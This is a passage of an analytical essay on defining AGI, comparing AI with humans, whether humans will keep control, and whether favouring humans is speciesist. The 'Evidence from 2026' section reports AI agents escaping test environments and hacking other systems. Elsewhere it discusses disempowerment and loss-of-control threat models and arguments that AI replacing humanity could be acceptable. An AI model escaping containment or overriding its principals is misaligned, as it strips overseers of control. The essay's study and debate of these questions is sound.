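Measuring machines against humans can also mislead in a single experiment. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a test, from competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. The two can differ, as when a nervous student fails a test despite knowing the answers, or another passes by cheating.

One bias they describe, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model must lack a competence if it fails a test of it. The model may instead have failed because the test made an extra demand, or because it had to answer at once when it needed to work through intermediate steps. One process inside a model can also interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network developed a general method for such sums, but answers it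 had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed those answers.

Hu and Frank's study of grammar shows how much can depend on the form of a test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is correct and "every child have studied" is not. The researcher could show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask for the number of the better one. To answer correctly, the model has to be sensitive to the grammar, but it also has to interpret a question about sentences, connect each sentence with its number and produce the right digit. Correct answers over many such pairs are good evidence that the model has learned the rule, but if it fails, the researcher can't tell which step went wrong.

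The other method is to compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. A language model works by estimating how likely each piece of text is, so the researcher doesn't need to ask it anything. If the model regularly gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, it is sensitive to the rule, whether or not it can answer questions about it. Hu and Frank tried both methods on models of different sizes and with several sets of sentences, and the probabilities often showed more grammatical ability than the answers did. Millière and Rathkopf agree with them that the direct question tests an additional skill. Researchers can easily forget this because English-speaking adults find the question trivial.

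Probabilities can mislead too. In a single pair, a model might give "has" a higher probability only because it is the more common word, so the researcher needs many pairs, including some in which "have" is correct. Good probabilities also don't show that the model could explain the rule or correct an essay. A school choosing a grammar checker should therefore look at the model's answers, while a scientist studying what the model has learned has more reason to look at the probabilities.

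An enthusiast could excuse every failure by blaming auxiliary factors. Millière and Rathkopf's treatment of the grammar case suggests two checks. The extra demand must lower the model's performance, which a researcher can test by removing it, and it must be separate from the ability in question. The dispute over shuffled alphabets is hard to settle partly because people disagree about whether counting along an alphabet is separate from reasoning by analogy.

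Unlike auxiliary oversight, which concerns failures, mechanistic chauvinism concerns a model's successes. It is the refusal, described earlier, to credit a model with an ability because the model uses a nonhuman method. Morris and colleagues guard against this by defining AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to the bias, because they ask whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, and they distrust tests that it could pass by "compensatory strategies". Whether this is chauvinism depends on how well the strategy works. It seems unfair to mark down a model with a poor memory if it keeps written notes and can use them as flexibly as a person uses memories, but it deserves the lower mark if the notes fail whenever the material is unfamiliar.

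One could defend measuring machines against humans on the grounds that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that language models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research should start from human abilities, but they would use those abilities as a guide to what to look for, without requiring a machine's abilities to match them.

### Which human?

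People who accept measuring AI against humans still have to say which humans they mean. Morris and colleagues use adults with the relevant skill, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and *From AGI to ASI* uses roughly the median person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) grades tasks from 0 to 5+ by how rare success is among people. At level 3, for instance, a group of 1,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one who succeeds, which means that about three in 1,000 people succeed.

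Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how the comparison with humans is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves out which humans, which tasks, and how much help and effort each side gets. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under three other families, and under definitions based on economic value it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The evidence about the systems was the same throughout, so the different results came from the definitions. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the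 scoring alone, so another researcher might classify some of them differently.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such choices are never purely technical. They regard intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to say that it is good behaviour of some kind, so people with different values can reasonably define intelligence differently. They classify definitions of AGI by the choices behind them, and several of these choices concern the human being in the comparison:

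- **Physical work.** Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, while a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- **Individuals or groups.** Most tests compare a machine with one person working alone. Nick Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellectual ability of humanity.
- **Economic value.** OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which leaves out much that people do for each other without pay.
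- **Choosing goals.** Many definitions measure only how well an agent achieves its goals. A different definition could include judging which goals are worth having, and an AI that met it might refuse some of the goals that people gave it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues never explain why physical tasks don't count. This is a little unfair, since Morris and colleagues do say that robotics lags behind other kinds of AI and that most definitions concern cognitive tasks. But while slow progress in robotics is a reason to expect AGI sooner if physical work is excluded, it doesn't show that a nurse's or a plumber's physical skill matters less. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also apply the taxonomy to Chollet, who they think assumes a single range of human tasks although people differ widely in what they do. Critics of human intelligence tests have long made similar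 complaints, such as that the tests ignore how disabled people manage in their own surroundings.

In the later paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further and recommend that researchers give up AGI as their guiding aim. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals. Another is presuming value-neutrality. They cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example, because it presents a choice about what to value as a technical matter. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, chosen with the help of more disciplines and communities. If the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, so they still put people first in the purpose of machines while rejecting human ability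 as the target.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the comparison also harms people's idea of themselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes questioning the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference. She asked how a machine without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" just by solving problems faster. She thinks the word reduces a human being to a performer of tasks, and so hides what people value about being human. She shares Bengio's concern about putting powerful, unreliable systems in charge of infrastructure and weapons, but thinks the case can be made without calling them "superhuman".

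It is harmless to call a machine "superhuman" at a specific task, such as chess. Vallor objects to using "superhuman AI" without naming a task, so that it comes to mean something greater than a human being. The objection would hold even if machines turned out to be conscious, because a test score would still leave out most of what a person is. It does not weaken warnings about losing control of AI, since those depend on what a system can do.

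### One human level in 2026?

Results from November 2026 make it hard to place AI at any single human level. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The achievement belongs to both Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him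 in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Kelly and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. They tested 18 models and found that models could solve nearly all of the questions given several tries. On a single try, the best five models got 96% to 98% right. When they required consistency across repeated tries and across the four variants in each family, the same five models averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra time to think gave limited help with visual perception, much less than it did with text.

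The scales described above treat these two results very differently.

| Scale | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Errors on easy visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Beyond any mathematician, on one task | Low ratings on tasks that almost every adult can do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No gain, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics | Fewer points for visual processing, which is worth 10% |
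| *General Scales* | A success in the top category, 5+ | Failures at or near level 0 |
| Legg and Hutter | No computable effect | No computable effect |

The scale proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues would place a machine that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis no closer to AGI than one that is merely good at calculus. This is because the scale is meant to measure what a well-educated adult can do, and such adults do not prove the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who treated the score as a measure of how powerful AI has become would therefore overlook the proof.

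Kelly and colleagues tested many models, while the proof came from Claude working with a mathematician, so the two results don't describe one machine. Kelly and colleagues also built their exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, which makes it better for finding weak spots than for measuring how common they are. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by establishing, independently of how models perform, that people can do its visual tasks. It covers seven kinds of task and also finds that current models are consistently weak on things people see easily.

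This unevenness counts against the claim, mentioned earlier, that machines will reach human level in most abilities at about the same time. Machines passed human level in some kinds of mathematics while still making visual mistakes that few adults would make. The date of "human-level AI" therefore depends heavily on the definition, and forecasters also answer differently depending on how the question is worded. Unreliable vision could be enough to delay AGI if the definition requires human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, but it might not matter if the definition requires only most of them.

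The models' visual errors have no bearing on whether the steps of the proof are valid, and the Lean community and Rubinstein checked the proof by computer. The errors also do not show that the models cannot see, since a model that answers a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next seems to have some competence that it uses unreliably. The difference between unreliable competence and none matters less to someone who needs the right answer every time, such as a blind person asking what a road sign says.

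Researchers call AI "jagged" because it fails at some things people find easy and succeeds at some they find hard. People would also look jagged on a scale that treated a computer's abilities as normal, since they can recognise a friend in a crowd but can't reliably multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. Results from 2026 alone can't show whether AI's gaps will last. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0 out of 10 for visual processing, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 4.

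For safety, the order in which a system gains abilities may matter more than when their average reaches some human level. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could help someone make a weapon while its overall rating was still well below a skilled adult's.

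## Is it safe to assume that humans will stay in charge?

A machine that falls short of human level in some respects can still escape human control, so the premise that people will keep control needs separate support. The sceptic who wrote of AI systems that "it is humans who will decide what they do" made a forecast. This differs from the claim that people *can* stay in charge, which means only that some course of action open to them would keep them there, and from the claim that they *should*, which is a value judgement.

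A person may believe that humanity can keep control of AI and still expect humanity to lose it, just as someone may believe that a riverside town can build a flood wall and still expect the town to flood because it won't build one.

The words "humans" and "in charge" are also vague. If five executives commanded all the world's AI systems, humans would be in charge, but nearly everyone would have lost influence. A parliament might keep its legal authority while AI systems that no member understood wrote and administered its laws. Human disempowerment means a lasting loss of human influence over the course of events, whether or not humans go extinct, and it could happen while people still held every official position.

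### Losing influence without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system ever plots against them. They note that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes and staff the army, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate influence, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

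Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses will have less reason to produce what workers would have bought.

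Humans could lose control without anyone wanting that to happen. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security for human workers, and few similar rules apply to software. Once students expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which gives employers another reason to use the machines.

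Governments need people too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly and others for the view that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed capable workers and motivated soldiers. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would no longer face that risk.

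The argument about culture is less familiar. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited the harm that ideologies can do. If AI systems can create beliefs and pass them on, a belief could spread even if it ruined the human communities that held it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, and this text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

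Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can use some of the money to lobby against rules that protect workers. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people become wealthier but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. The first stages might be pleasant. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

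This argument about incentives holds only if AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, institutions that come to need people less also serve them less, and people fail to stop this while they still can. The last condition seems the most open to dispute.

### Property, votes and human company

People who own shares in AI companies, or the land those companies build on, would still have an income if wages disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on capital or government payments, but expect owners to lose their part in economic decisions because AI systems would act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. But shareholders already profit from companies they do not understand, so complexity alone need not dispossess them. A greater danger for owners is that property rights depend on courts and police, and states have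 seized property before. Ownership also offers no protection to people who have only their labour to sell.

The law could protect people whether or not they own property. But it works through the people who draft, interpret and enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over much of this work. Statutes might then become so complicated that nobody could use them without an AI system's help. Most people already need a lawyer to go to court, so at first they would just depend more on expert help. That dependence would become different in kind if human lawyers couldn't follow the law either.

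Voters could use their power to tax AI profits and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue. The comparison with oil states is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so good institutions may survive such money if they exist before it arrives. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the police, so Norway does not show what would happen to a democracy that needed none of this from its citizens.

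People may also continue to want human work because a human does it, as they do at a concert or a football match. *From AGI to ASI* raises another possibility, that many intellectual tasks will still require people. Those tasks would become bottlenecks, which should give the people who do them some bargaining power but would also increase the pressure to automate the work. A preference for human company is more durable, since no machine satisfies it, however cheap. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone has this preference, because a growing number of people already describe AI models as close friends.

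However strongly people prefer human work, they need money to pay for it. A barber and a piano teacher can keep paying each other, but both have to buy food and electricity, so some of their customers need an income from elsewhere. If the owners of AI companies spent heavily on human services, many people could earn a good living. But if the government drew its revenue from machines and used machines to keep order, those people would still have less political leverage than workers have now.

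Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback between institutions only where it makes matters worse. A realistic scenario would also include the movements, conflicts and changes of opinion that might slow AI down or turn it back. Jedlička borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Their decision depends on events and on how they interpret them. For example, if enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

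Jedlička slightly overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protest. But they mostly assert that these pressures would outweigh the resistance, and Jedlička is right that they examine the resistance less carefully than the pressures.

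People can resist most effectively while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. But if wages rise at first, people may see little reason to resist then, and by the time the harm is obvious they may have lost their strongest means of pressure. Jedlička expects more varied futures than the gradual scenarios allow, though he does not predict that people will stay in charge either. One of these futures is what he calls a social singularity, a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, possibly before such AI exists.

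Owners, voters and protesters have real powers today, so it is reasonable to think people can keep control. They will keep it only if they use those powers in time, and the objections to Kulveit and colleagues give no strong reason to assume they will.

### Plans that need wages or governments to last

A forecast or plan may depend on present institutions surviving, even though its author never argues that they will. An assumption like this is load-bearing if the conclusion or plan would change were it false.

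One example is Cognitive Industrialization, a scenario in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that starts from the falling cost of running AI. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of four each year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that today's best models can do only at great expense would become a commodity, and customers could switch between suppliers. The scenario includes large effects on jobs, the economy and politics, and it does not require any further breakthrough in what AI can do.

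The report asks readers to imagine that "virtually anyone" could pay a few dollars for AI work on the scale of recent mathematical discoveries. This scenario assumes that people have money to spend, suppliers compete for it and some authority enforces contracts. The calculation of computing costs doesn't depend on these assumptions, since costs could fall even if wages disappeared, but the conclusion that nearly everyone would benefit does. The report does say that the effects on the economy and jobs depend on further assumptions.

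Elon Musk predicts that humans will lose control, but his plan for that future seems to need a working government. *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) describes his July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of the *Economist*. Musk expected AI to exceed human intelligence within five years and humans to stop being in charge of the world within ten. He also said that "money won't matter in 2036", because robots would produce more than anyone could consume, and that everyone would have a high income without working. When Beddoes asked how people would get this income, he suggested that the Treasury send them cheques. She objected that this would cause inflation, and he answered that the abundance of goods would prevent it.

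Their argument about inflation leaves out a more basic difficulty. The US Treasury makes payments because Congress authorises them and officials carry them out. If humans are no longer in charge, there has to be some other reason for the payments to continue and to go to everyone. Musk could reply that the cheques are for the years before 2036. But even when money no longer matters, some person or machine will decide who gets the food and the houses. However abundant these are, the plan still needs either a human institution that keeps its authority or an AI that chooses to be generous.

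### Control as something people have to secure

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, expects people to lose control if companies continue on their present course, but argues that people can still choose a different one. He is more pessimistic than many alignment researchers because he thinks that superintelligence would be uncontrollable by its nature and that many dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

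Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that plays chess brilliantly has only intelligence, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision lacks autonomy. He thinks the danger comes from combining all three at or above the highest human level. He wants governments to prevent that combination but let companies keep building "Tool AI", powerful systems that lack at least one of the three properties and stay under human control.

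Aguirre's proposal has four parts. Companies would measure and report the computing power they use. Governments would cap how much anyone may use to train or run an AI system, partly through security features built into the chips. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even without negligence, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection. Regulators would demand more evidence of safety for more dangerous systems. Aguirre considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

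Fixed caps on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. If this continued for five years, developers would need only about 1/243 of the computing power they need today for the same performance. To hold AI at the same level, governments would have to keep lowering the caps or rely more on the other measures.

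The proposal also depends on governments keeping their authority long enough to act. This assumes less than Musk does, since Aguirre relies on governments while people still run them. He admits that the political will is missing, but hopes it will come once people realise what companies are building.

Even if governments adopted all four measures, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe might continue. An obedient tool with little autonomy can still let one worker do the job of fifty, and a government can still collect its revenue from the company that owns the tool. Aguirre expects Tool AI to be disruptive and calls for new ways of sharing its benefits. Whether people keep their influence depends on how many of them still do work that others need once such tools are in use.

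### Evidence from 2026

Researchers have some recent evidence on whether today's AI systems could escape human control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

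AI's limited ability is only a temporary reason for confidence. A keeper who is safe with a lion cub because it is small can't count on the same protection a year later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, suggests that Anthropic's models may be approaching the point where this reason no longer holds. The review concerns the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself, and METR had access to a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

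Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Such cases count against the sceptic's claim that humans decide what AI systems do, at least if the claim covers every action. They do not show that people have lost control of AI as a whole.

The two METR reviews provide less evidence about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every system did as its owner asked. To detect it, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of economic output that goes to AI, counted separately from labour and capital, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They would also track how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch is made by machines. They concede that these measures are hard to interpret, because nobody has an outside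 standard for how well an economy or a culture serves people.

### Will *Homo sapiens* last?

People could lose control and still survive. Kulveit and colleagues compare one such future to an industrial farm, where the cattle have food and shelter but neither understand nor influence the system that provides them. Human descendants might also keep control after changing so much that a biologist would no longer call them *Homo sapiens*. Assuming that the species will last is therefore different from assuming that humans will stay in control, and evidence for one assumption does not necessarily support the other.

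Enhancement would change human bodies or brains, for instance through genetic engineering or implants. Suppose that in 2150 people with brain implants govern the world, and the implants do most of their thinking. Whether humans are still in charge would then depend partly on what counts as a human, and more facts about the implants might not settle the question. A forecaster therefore has to define "human" before making a definite claim about who will be in charge in 2150.

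Uploading would mean running a copy of a person's mind on a computer. Some people hope this would let humans keep pace with machines, though philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person. *From AGI to ASI* cautions that even a superintelligence might not be able to upload human brains, just as it might not be able to cure ageing. Plans to preserve human influence through uploading therefore depend on a technology that may never exist.

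Aguirre writes that societies have already limited the bioengineering of humans, and treats this as a precedent for limiting AI. If he is right, people also have some choice over the future of the species. But a law against altering human embryos would not protect people from being replaced by machines, so both kinds of limit would be needed.

Musk has talked publicly about AI replacing humans for more than a decade. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he was more cheerful about the idea in October 2026, when he said humanity's success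 could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he was still concerned about safety.

Musk returned to the subject on 1 December in a *Tablet* magazine podcast, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He expected the total intelligence of machines to reach perhaps millions of times that of living things, and again suggested that humans might be only the bootloader. But he said he was still on humanity's side, and that ideally a superintelligence would look after people. He also recalled his break with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a speciesist for worrying about what AI might do to humans.

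Musk can expect machines to take over and still want people to survive without contradicting himself, because a superintelligence could look after people who were no longer in charge. The October remark goes further by changing what would count as success. By that standard alone, humanity would still have succeeded if superintelligence spread through space after the last human had died.

The bootloader image also makes the handover seem inevitable. An engineer designs a bootloader to give up control, but nobody designed humanity for this purpose, and people can decide not to build the system that would replace them. Mylius criticised thinkers who placed humans at the end of evolution, and the bootloader image similarly places machines there.

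In the December interview, Musk suggested that AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. Its designers would have to specify who belongs to humanity. If they left out people with implants or uploaded minds, the AI might restrict those people's freedom to increase everyone else's.

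## Is it a bias to put humans first?

Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist", a word that comes from a debate about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that people who favour their own species make the same mistake as racists and sexists. If Singer is right, some of the worry about AI replacing humanity may rest on a prejudice. His critics think loyalty to humanity needs no excuse. The dispute is about values, but both sides also rely on factual assumptions about AI.

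### The argument for impartiality

*All Animals Are Equal* (Singer, 1986; first published in 1974) starts from equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, strength and kindness, so "all humans are equal" cannot describe their abilities. Singer reads it as an instruction to give equal interests equal weight, whoever has them, which does not require equal treatment. A pig can't vote, so it makes no sense to talk of its right to vote, but it has an interest in not being hurt.

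Singer follows Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, in holding that the test for whether a being has interests is sentience, the capacity to suffer or to enjoy things. A mouse would suffer if a schoolboy kicked it along the road, but a stone would not. Singer rejects intelligence as the test because babies and some people with severe brain damage are less intelligent than many animals. He asks scientists who experiment on apes whether they would instead use an orphaned human infant no more aware than the ape. Those who refuse are favouring the infant because it is human.

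With further steps added for AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. Every being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests.
3. Species, like race and sex, does not in itself change how much an interest matters.
4. It is therefore a prejudice to give an interest extra weight just because a human has it.
5. Whether a being consists of cells or silicon does not change the weight of its interests either.
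6. Some future AI systems will be sentient and could build a civilisation of their own.
7. That civilisation could contain as much well-being as a human one.
8. Anyone who still prefers a human future must therefore give some further reason, or else is favouring humans for being human.

Singer's essay supports the first four steps, which are about values and what follows from them. Steps 6 and 7 are predictions, and someone could accept everything Singer says about animals and still reject both.

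### Does the case for delaying AI favour humans?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, and its longtermists give great weight to the far future. Many of these longtermists want to delay advanced AI. They reason that delay would give researchers time to make AI safer, which would make extinction less likely. Since extinction would destroy nearly all future value, they think even a small reduction in its probability is worth more than reaching a good future slightly sooner.

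In 2025 Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, argued that this reasoning is less utilitarian than it looks. He accepts it for an asteroid strike, which would leave nobody to build a future. But an AI that wiped out humanity might fill the galaxy with thinking beings, and if their lives mattered as much as human lives, most of the future's value would survive. A longtermist who believes that human extinction by AI would destroy nearly all of that value therefore needs another premise. Barnett suspects that most rely on the idea that the human species is worth preserving for its own sake.

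Barnett grants that a utilitarian could supply a different premise, such as that AI will lack consciousness or will cause great suffering, but he complains that advocates of delay seldom argue for one. Critics answered that Barnett was the one making a strong claim, since he had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one. He replied that nobody has much evidence either way, so people should suspend judgement. But the evidence isn't quite balanced, because people know that human lives can contain happiness and don't yet know this about any AI.

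Barnett also argued that delay could harm people who are alive now. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during a ten-year pause. If medicine developed by AI would have saved all of them, then, counting only people now alive, the pause would be worth it only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 8.3 percentage points. In Barnett's example, the pause cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. If the medicine would have saved only a third of them, a cut of about 2.8 points would be enough. One critic expected a pause to reduce the risk by well over one point a year. This part of the disagreement depends on how dangerous AI is and how much it would do for medicine, not on species.

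*Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* (JKM, 2026), published on an effective altruism forum in August, gives three examples of what JKM calls human-centric missteps. The first is the emphasis on human survival. JKM doubts that survival is good overall, because people might spread factory farming to other planets or create digital beings that suffer. The second is the emphasis on avoiding human disempowerment, which assumes that people would make better use of the future than whatever replaced them. The third is the effort to align AI with human values, because those values may be mistaken. JKM would give higher priority to the welfare of digital minds and to improving the future that people will have if they survive.

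The essay's argument is more careful than its title suggests. JKM still wants humans to flourish, and distinguishes the fear of losing control to AI from the fear that a few people will use AI to dominate everyone else. An impartial person has good reason to worry about tyranny, whether the tyrant is a human or an AI.

One reader, Nick Laing, replied that he was happy for longtermists to favour humans and did not think they were hiding it. He thought the criticism probably applied only to people who believe pleasure and pain are all that matter. This seems too narrow, since someone who believes in equal rights for all sentient beings could make the same criticism. Laing also suggested two schools of thought, one that openly serves human interests and one that tries to be completely impartial. JKM found it plausible that an impartial person could defend the existing priorities, but was disappointed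 by the reply that favouring humans is simply fine.

### Williams on loyalty to humanity

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that favouring humans is fine, and that people who call it a prejudice misunderstand where values come from. *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006) begins with the idea that humans have some definite importance in the universe. Renaissance writers praised man as the most perfect of creatures and Luther thought him wretchedly fallen, but both assumed that the human condition mattered to the cosmos. Williams finds the same assumption in people who feel that human life is absurd because the universe is so large. They think humanity has failed a test of cosmic significance, but Williams argues that there is no such test, because things can be important only from somebody's point of view.

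Williams argues that people who favour humans need only believe that humans are more important *to us*. Their position doesn't depend on an absolute ranking of species, which could not exist without a cosmic point of view. Similarly, a mother can rush to her own child in a playground without claiming that the child is the best one there.

A critic may still ask why "it's a human being" should be a reason to help when "he's white" is no reason to give a man a job. Williams answers that the two prejudices, if both are prejudices, work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character, but people who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building send help without relying on any claim about human abilities. Williams admits that a critic could take this as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.

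But Williams thinks the critics face the same difficulty. Singer holds that killing is more serious when the victim is a "person", a being with qualities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those qualities should count when being human does not. If they count because people value them, then being human should count too, since people also value humanity. If they count because the universe is better for containing them, the argument again relies on the cosmic point of view. Singer answers that persons can suffer in special ways, so Williams turns to suffering itself.

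Utilitarians sometimes explain impartial concern by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it on equally. Williams thinks that being this observer, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone really guided by the observer's outlook would destroy the planet. He still thinks people have reason to extend their sympathies to animals, but he regards this as a human disposition, as the word "humane" suggests, and not as a requirement that comes from outside human life.

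Williams ends the essay by imagining that intelligent aliens visit Earth. Animals cannot argue with people, so the only moral question about them is how people should treat them, but these aliens would have views of their own. If they were hostile, people would simply defend themselves. Williams finds it harder to say what people should do if the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and much better at running peaceful societies. These aliens have learned that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they offer to manage humanity and painlessly remove its prejudices, along with some of its other peculiarities.

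Some people would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea people already have. It is why they give humans special consideration now. They seldom have to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to a different species.

Williams then supposes that the aliens, without malice, decide that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who accept only principles that every rational being could share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not rule out that their hesitation was another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

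### Singer, Savulescu and the defenders of Williams

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Singer's 2009 answer to that question: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if there really were none, he said, people should resist the instinct to back their own tribe. He also objected that an ideal observer would take on the world's happiness as well as its suffering, so only an extreme pessimist would expect the observer to want to destroy everything.

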